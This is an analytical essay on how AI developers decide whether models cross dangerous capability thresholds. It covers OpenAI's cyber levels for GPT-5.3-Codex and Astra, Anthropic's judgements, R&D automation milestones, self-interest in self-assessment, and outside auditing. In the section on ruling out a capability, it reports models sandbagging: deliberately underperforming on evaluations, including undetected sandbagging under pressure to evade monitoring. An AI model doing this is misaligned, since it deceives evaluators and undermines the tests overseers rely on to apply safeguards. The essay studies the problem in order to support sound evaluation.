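The rule for pass marks, which weighs the harm of a false "yes" against that of a false "no", also tells a developer when to act. Suppose the probability that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold is *p*. Adding safeguards to a model that hasn't crossed it costs *F*, the price of a false alarm, such as a delayed release. Doing nothing about a model that has crossed it costs *M*, the price of a miss. The expected costs are (1 − *p*) × *F* and *p* × *M*, so the developer should act when

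*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*)

If a miss is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, the developer should act at a probability of 1%.

*M* is the expected damage from leaving a dangerous model without safeguards. It is less than the full cost of a catastrophe because the model might still do no harm. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which sets out the company's safety triggers, covers harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Suppose a dangerous model without safeguards has a 1% chance of causing $200 billion in damage, so that *M* is $2 billion. If a delay costs $100 million, the developer should act when *p* is above 0.1 / 2.1, or about 5%.

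*F* depends on which precaution the developer takes. Extra monitoring may cost little, while stopping development costs a lot, so evidence that justifies monitoring may not justify stopping. A developer can therefore start with cheap precautions and add expensive ones as the evidence gets stronger.

### Ruling a capability out

A failed test doesn't always bring the probability low enough. Suppose a developer starts with *p* = 20%. Its test flags 90% of the models that have the dangerous capability, and wrongly flags 10% of those that don't. If the test doesn't flag the model, the remaining probability is

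(0.2 × 0.1) / (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.9) ≈ 2.7%

That is still above 1%. A second negative result, from a test whose errors are independent of the first test's errors, would lower it to about 0.3%.

The calculation is less reassuring if models sometimes underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If sandbagging cut the test's detection rate from 90% to 50%, one negative result would leave a probability of about 12% that the model has the capability. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the evaluation group Apollo Research found that this programming model sometimes sandbagged on biology and chemistry questions, even when its instructions gave it no explicit reason to. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected when testers pushed it to evade monitoring. This result doesn't show how often Astra sandbags unprompted.

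Developers can also score tests so that doubtful results count toward crossing a threshold. On one set of biology questions, GPT-5.3-Codex refused to answer or gave a deliberately limited answer 8.3% of the time. When OpenAI decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, it counts these responses as successes, since an attacker might find a way around the refusal. It would make no sense to count them that way when announcing that a model is good at biology, because a refusal doesn't show that the model could have answered correctly.

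### OpenAI's "High" level

In December 2025 OpenAI said it was planning "as though each new model could reach 'high' levels of cybersecurity capability", according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' best score on a set of hacking puzzles had risen from 27% in August to 76% in November.

A model reaches High, the second-highest level in OpenAI's framework, if it "removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", either by "automating end-to-end cyber operations against reasonably hardened targets" or by automatically finding and exploiting the kinds of flaw that matter in real attacks. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 version, calls this definition vague and points out that AI might greatly help human attackers before it automates their work.

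In February 2026 OpenAI applied the High level to GPT-5.3-Codex. In the system card, the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the level but could not rule it out. OpenAI used three tests as early warnings: professional hacking puzzles, a benchmark of web application flaws called CVE-Bench, and a set of simulated networks called Cyber Range. It ruled out High capability if a model failed any of them, as earlier models had, but did not consider passing all three enough to establish it. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model to pass all three.

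The Cyber Range score uses a generous scoring rule, which can suit a safety trigger because an attacker may need only one success. OpenAI gave the model 16 attempts at each scenario and counted one success as a pass. A model that succeeds on 10% of attempts would pass a scenario with a probability of 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. GPT-5.3-Codex passed 12 of the 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor, GPT-5.2-Codex, but we can't tell from this how reliable it was.

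The CVE-Bench result is less convincing. OpenAI used this test to measure consistency, which it said GPT-5.2-Codex had lacked. The two models scored 87% and 90%. With 34 challenges and three runs of each, the gap is about three runs in 102, which could easily be chance. If OpenAI judged consistency mainly by this test, it had almost as little basis for ruling out the older model as the newer one.

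An outside company, Irregular, also tested GPT-5.3-Codex. The model succeeded on 86% of simulated network attacks, up from 68% for GPT-5.2-Codex. It scored 72% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, slightly below its predecessor's 75%, and solved nothing on CyScenarioBench, which tests planning and carrying out attacks in several stages. These results would be weak evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex could automate a cyberattack, but they are compatible with taking precautions, because a model may do better with a different harness or a more skilled operator.

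Altman said on X that GPT-5.3-Codex was "our first model that hits 'high' for cybersecurity" (Fortune, 2026). In the system card, OpenAI had said only that it was treating the model as High as a precaution. Anyone who read just the post would have thought OpenAI had found that the model met the threshold.

### Astra and the "Critical" level

A model reaches the next level, Critical, if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, with no human help, it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity for "many hardened real-world critical systems". A zero-day exploit is an attack on a flaw that the software's makers don't yet know about. The second is that it can devise and carry out "end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" when given only a general goal.

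On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra was at this level. The post cited internal evaluations and experts' assessments but gave no scores. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring all use of the model as an agent. By 18 August, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) was describing "preliminary evidence" that Astra might meet the threshold. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) said that Astra met it.

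The September post gave some of the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 more recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and while taking it found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a hardened browser's protections to run commands on the computer, and took full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary account.

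The evidence strongly suggests that Astra can find and exploit new flaws, but the published evidence doesn't show that it meets the full definition. The first condition requires attacks on "many" critical systems, but the post describes a browser, an operating system and tests based on V8. It also doesn't specify how much the experts helped. OpenAI's summary says that Astra can work "without a person guiding each step", which is a weaker condition than working without human intervention. OpenAI may have had more evidence that it withheld for security reasons. A scientist could reasonably ask to see any such evidence before accepting the claim, while agreeing that OpenAI already had ample reason to act.

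OpenAI's restrictions also show how much a false alarm might have set the company back. *Research acceleration* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that in the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the training workloads it analysed. Increased work on other models offset about 85% of that fall. The delay to Astra was still a loss for OpenAI, but most of the hardware stayed in use. If *F* is lower than developers expect, they should act at a lower probability.

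### A threshold judged uncrossed

In *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed CB-2, its threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons, although it wrote that the model without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

The two statements are consistent, since a model could help a capable group without enabling it to make a new kind of weapon. But under a precautionary rule, "not crossed" needs more support than "treated as crossed", because a mistaken "not crossed" leaves the stronger safeguards off. That support is hard to get, because nobody can ethically ask a team to build a novel weapon to see whether the model helps, and the randomised trial tested laboratory novices, rather than a capable group, on much easier work.

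### The research intern

Developers also set and judge their own milestones of progress, and the usual burden of proof applies to these. In autumn 2025 OpenAI set a goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026, and on 6 September it announced that it had one, "according to our measurements". OpenAI defines the intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher "a few days".

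The definition is modest and fairly clear, but it sets no minimum success rate and no limit on how much direction a person may give. In the six months before the announcement, more than half of the agents' successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The definition allows for direction, but a stricter one might have excluded a system that needed so much help with tasks a person could finish within a working day.

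An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded, and OpenAI left out the cases where the outcome was uncertain, which could have a large effect on the success rate. For example, if 500 of 1,000 tasks clearly succeeded, 200 clearly failed and 300 were uncertain, the reported success rate would be 500 / 700, or 71%, but the true rate could be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

Much of the other evidence concerns how heavily researchers use the agents. By mid-August the median researcher was using more than $600 of computing a day at OpenAI's public prices, and the agents together worked 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. Heavy use suggests researchers find the agents worth having, but it doesn't measure how much research gets done. One internal help channel received fewer questions, which is better evidence because it suggests the agents were solving real problems. OpenAI acknowledges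 that the measures that are easiest to collect are hard to interpret.

OpenAI says that success rates on its researchers' tasks generally rose between January and July. The technology writer Ramez Naam, in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026), read the company's results on real research tasks as flat. In an earlier OpenAI result, GPT-5.3-Codex did slightly worse than GPT-5.2-Codex on 20 problems that had each held up a major project by at least a day. Different sets of tasks can show different trends, and outsiders can't rerun the models on the original tasks to find out which set is more representative.

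Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) criticized OpenAI for setting the goal, writing the definition, taking the measurements and publishing the grade itself. OpenAI's claim could still be true, and the company had committed to a date in advance, so it could have publicly missed its target. But it had set no pass mark, so it had a lot of freedom to decide whether it had met the target.

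The intern milestone is also close to one of OpenAI's safety triggers. Under the 2025 framework, a model reaches High for AI self-improvement when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with 2024. The same evidence of agents' work could therefore be too weak to prove that OpenAI has reached the milestone, even if it is strong enough that OpenAI can't rule out having reached High.

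### How much of the work Claude leads

On 17 September Anthropic published its R&D Automation Index, which estimates how much of its research and development (R&D) its own AI does. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that the index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI. The scale runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI does large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, it "leads", completing most of the task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In August, Claude led 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

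Using another organisation's scale gave Anthropic less freedom to choose a flattering definition. But Anthropic still took the measurements, using internal records that include Slack messages. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes the index as a prototype. Anthropic notes that its own models made the ratings. Even an unbiased model could get these wrong, because the line between "large parts" of a task and "most" of it is hard to draw.

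Even fairly small errors would matter. Suppose Claude really leads 20% of the work and collaborates on another 70%. If the rater moves 10% of each group into the other, the index will show

0.2 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 25%

An error of that size is too small to explain the reported rise from under 1%, provided Anthropic rated both months the same way. The exact figure of 26% is less certain.

The index also doesn't measure how much faster research is moving. If people's time were the only limit, and the 26% of work that Claude leads took none of it while everything else took as long as before, research would speed up by a factor of

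1 / (1 − 0.26) ≈ 1.35

For research to go twice as fast, people would also have to do the other 74% about one and a half times as fast.

Anthropic has used a doubling of research pace as a separate test. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August the company thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. This test compares the pace of research with what it would have been without AI, which nobody can observe. Staff can estimate it, but the programmers in METR's first trial thought AI had made them faster when it had made them slower.

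OpenAI tries to avoid this problem in its Critical level for self-improvement by using past progress as the baseline. One of the level's two conditions is that AI produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, and sustains that pace for several months. This would be fairly convincing evidence, but it would arrive only after months of the acceleration that the trigger is meant to control. The framework therefore includes an earlier warning sign, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which is harder to define.

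| Claim | Who wrote the definition | Who measured | Could an outsider repeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex treated as High | OpenAI | OpenAI, with separate tests by Irregular | Partly, since some of the tasks are public |
| Astra is Critical | OpenAI | OpenAI, with experts | Partly, with special access to the model |
| OpenAI has a research intern | OpenAI | OpenAI, with an AI classifier | Not without its internal records |
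| Claude leads 26% of R&D | Epoch AI wrote the scale | Anthropic, with its own models | Not without its internal records |
| Research is not yet twice as fast | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a later outside assessment by METR | Only with access to the company |

### The case for and against self-judgement

Developers know things that outsiders don't, because they can test a model months before its release, with its refusals switched off, and see how their own staff use it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* argues that public benchmarks can't show how much AI is speeding up AI development, and that measuring this requires evidence from inside the companies. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, also say that benchmarks may not reflect real automation, and propose other measures for companies to track, such as how AI research spending is split between labour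 and capital.

The difficulty is that developers have an interest in the verdict. A false alarm costs the developer time and sales, but the public bears much of the cost of a miss. Take a miss that is 99 times as costly as a false alarm, so that the developer ought to act at 1%. If the developer bears all of *F* but only a tenth of *M*, its own interests tell it to wait until *p* reaches

*F* / (*F* + 9.9*F*) ≈ 9%

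An entirely honest developer could avoid this by giving the public's losses the same weight as its own. But the people making the judgement work for a company that is trying to release a product.

Developers can also have an interest in overstating their models' capabilities. A claim that a model is dangerously capable may impress customers and investors, and a claim that AI does much of a company's research almost certainly will. We therefore can't correct for self-interest by assuming that developers always understate capabilities.

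OpenAI's framework has some internal checks. A Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. A board committee can review that decision, and the board can reverse it. However, the leadership appoints the group's members and can decide without them. Tests have pass marks set in advance, called indicative thresholds, but the final decision also rests on "holistic judgment". Judgment is useful when a test turns out to be faulty, but it also makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether OpenAI has followed its own rules.

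### Outside auditing

Outsiders already test capabilities, but mostly on terms that developers set. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI promises third-party evaluations "when available and feasible", and only if it decides that a model needs deeper testing. *When AI Builds AI*, published by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, says that information about the automation of AI research depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies".

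In September Anthropic promised to go further by placing evaluators from several outside organisations inside the company. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* that they would have access to systems, processes and data similar to what employees have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor the main measures. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match the commitment. Even deep access has limits. Most of the evidence behind METR's October assessment of Anthropic had to stay private.

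These promises don't yet legally require developers to let an auditor check a capability claim. On 29 September six companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a White House accord that provides for an external auditor at each company, but it is voluntary and can't be enforced in court. OpenAI has said that it and other developers should be required to publicly track their progress towards self-improving AI, and that it will continue to do so without such a requirement.

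An embedded evaluator could check Anthropic's index without publishing secrets. The evaluator would draw 400 tasks at random from the company's records and have people rate them without seeing Claude's ratings. If Claude really leads 26% of the work, the sample's estimate would usually fall within about four percentage points of that. The evaluator would need to publish only the totals from each set of ratings and how often the two sets agreed. For the research intern milestone, the evaluator could choose a set of new research tasks, each a few days long, and set the required success rate and the permitted amount of help before the agents begin.
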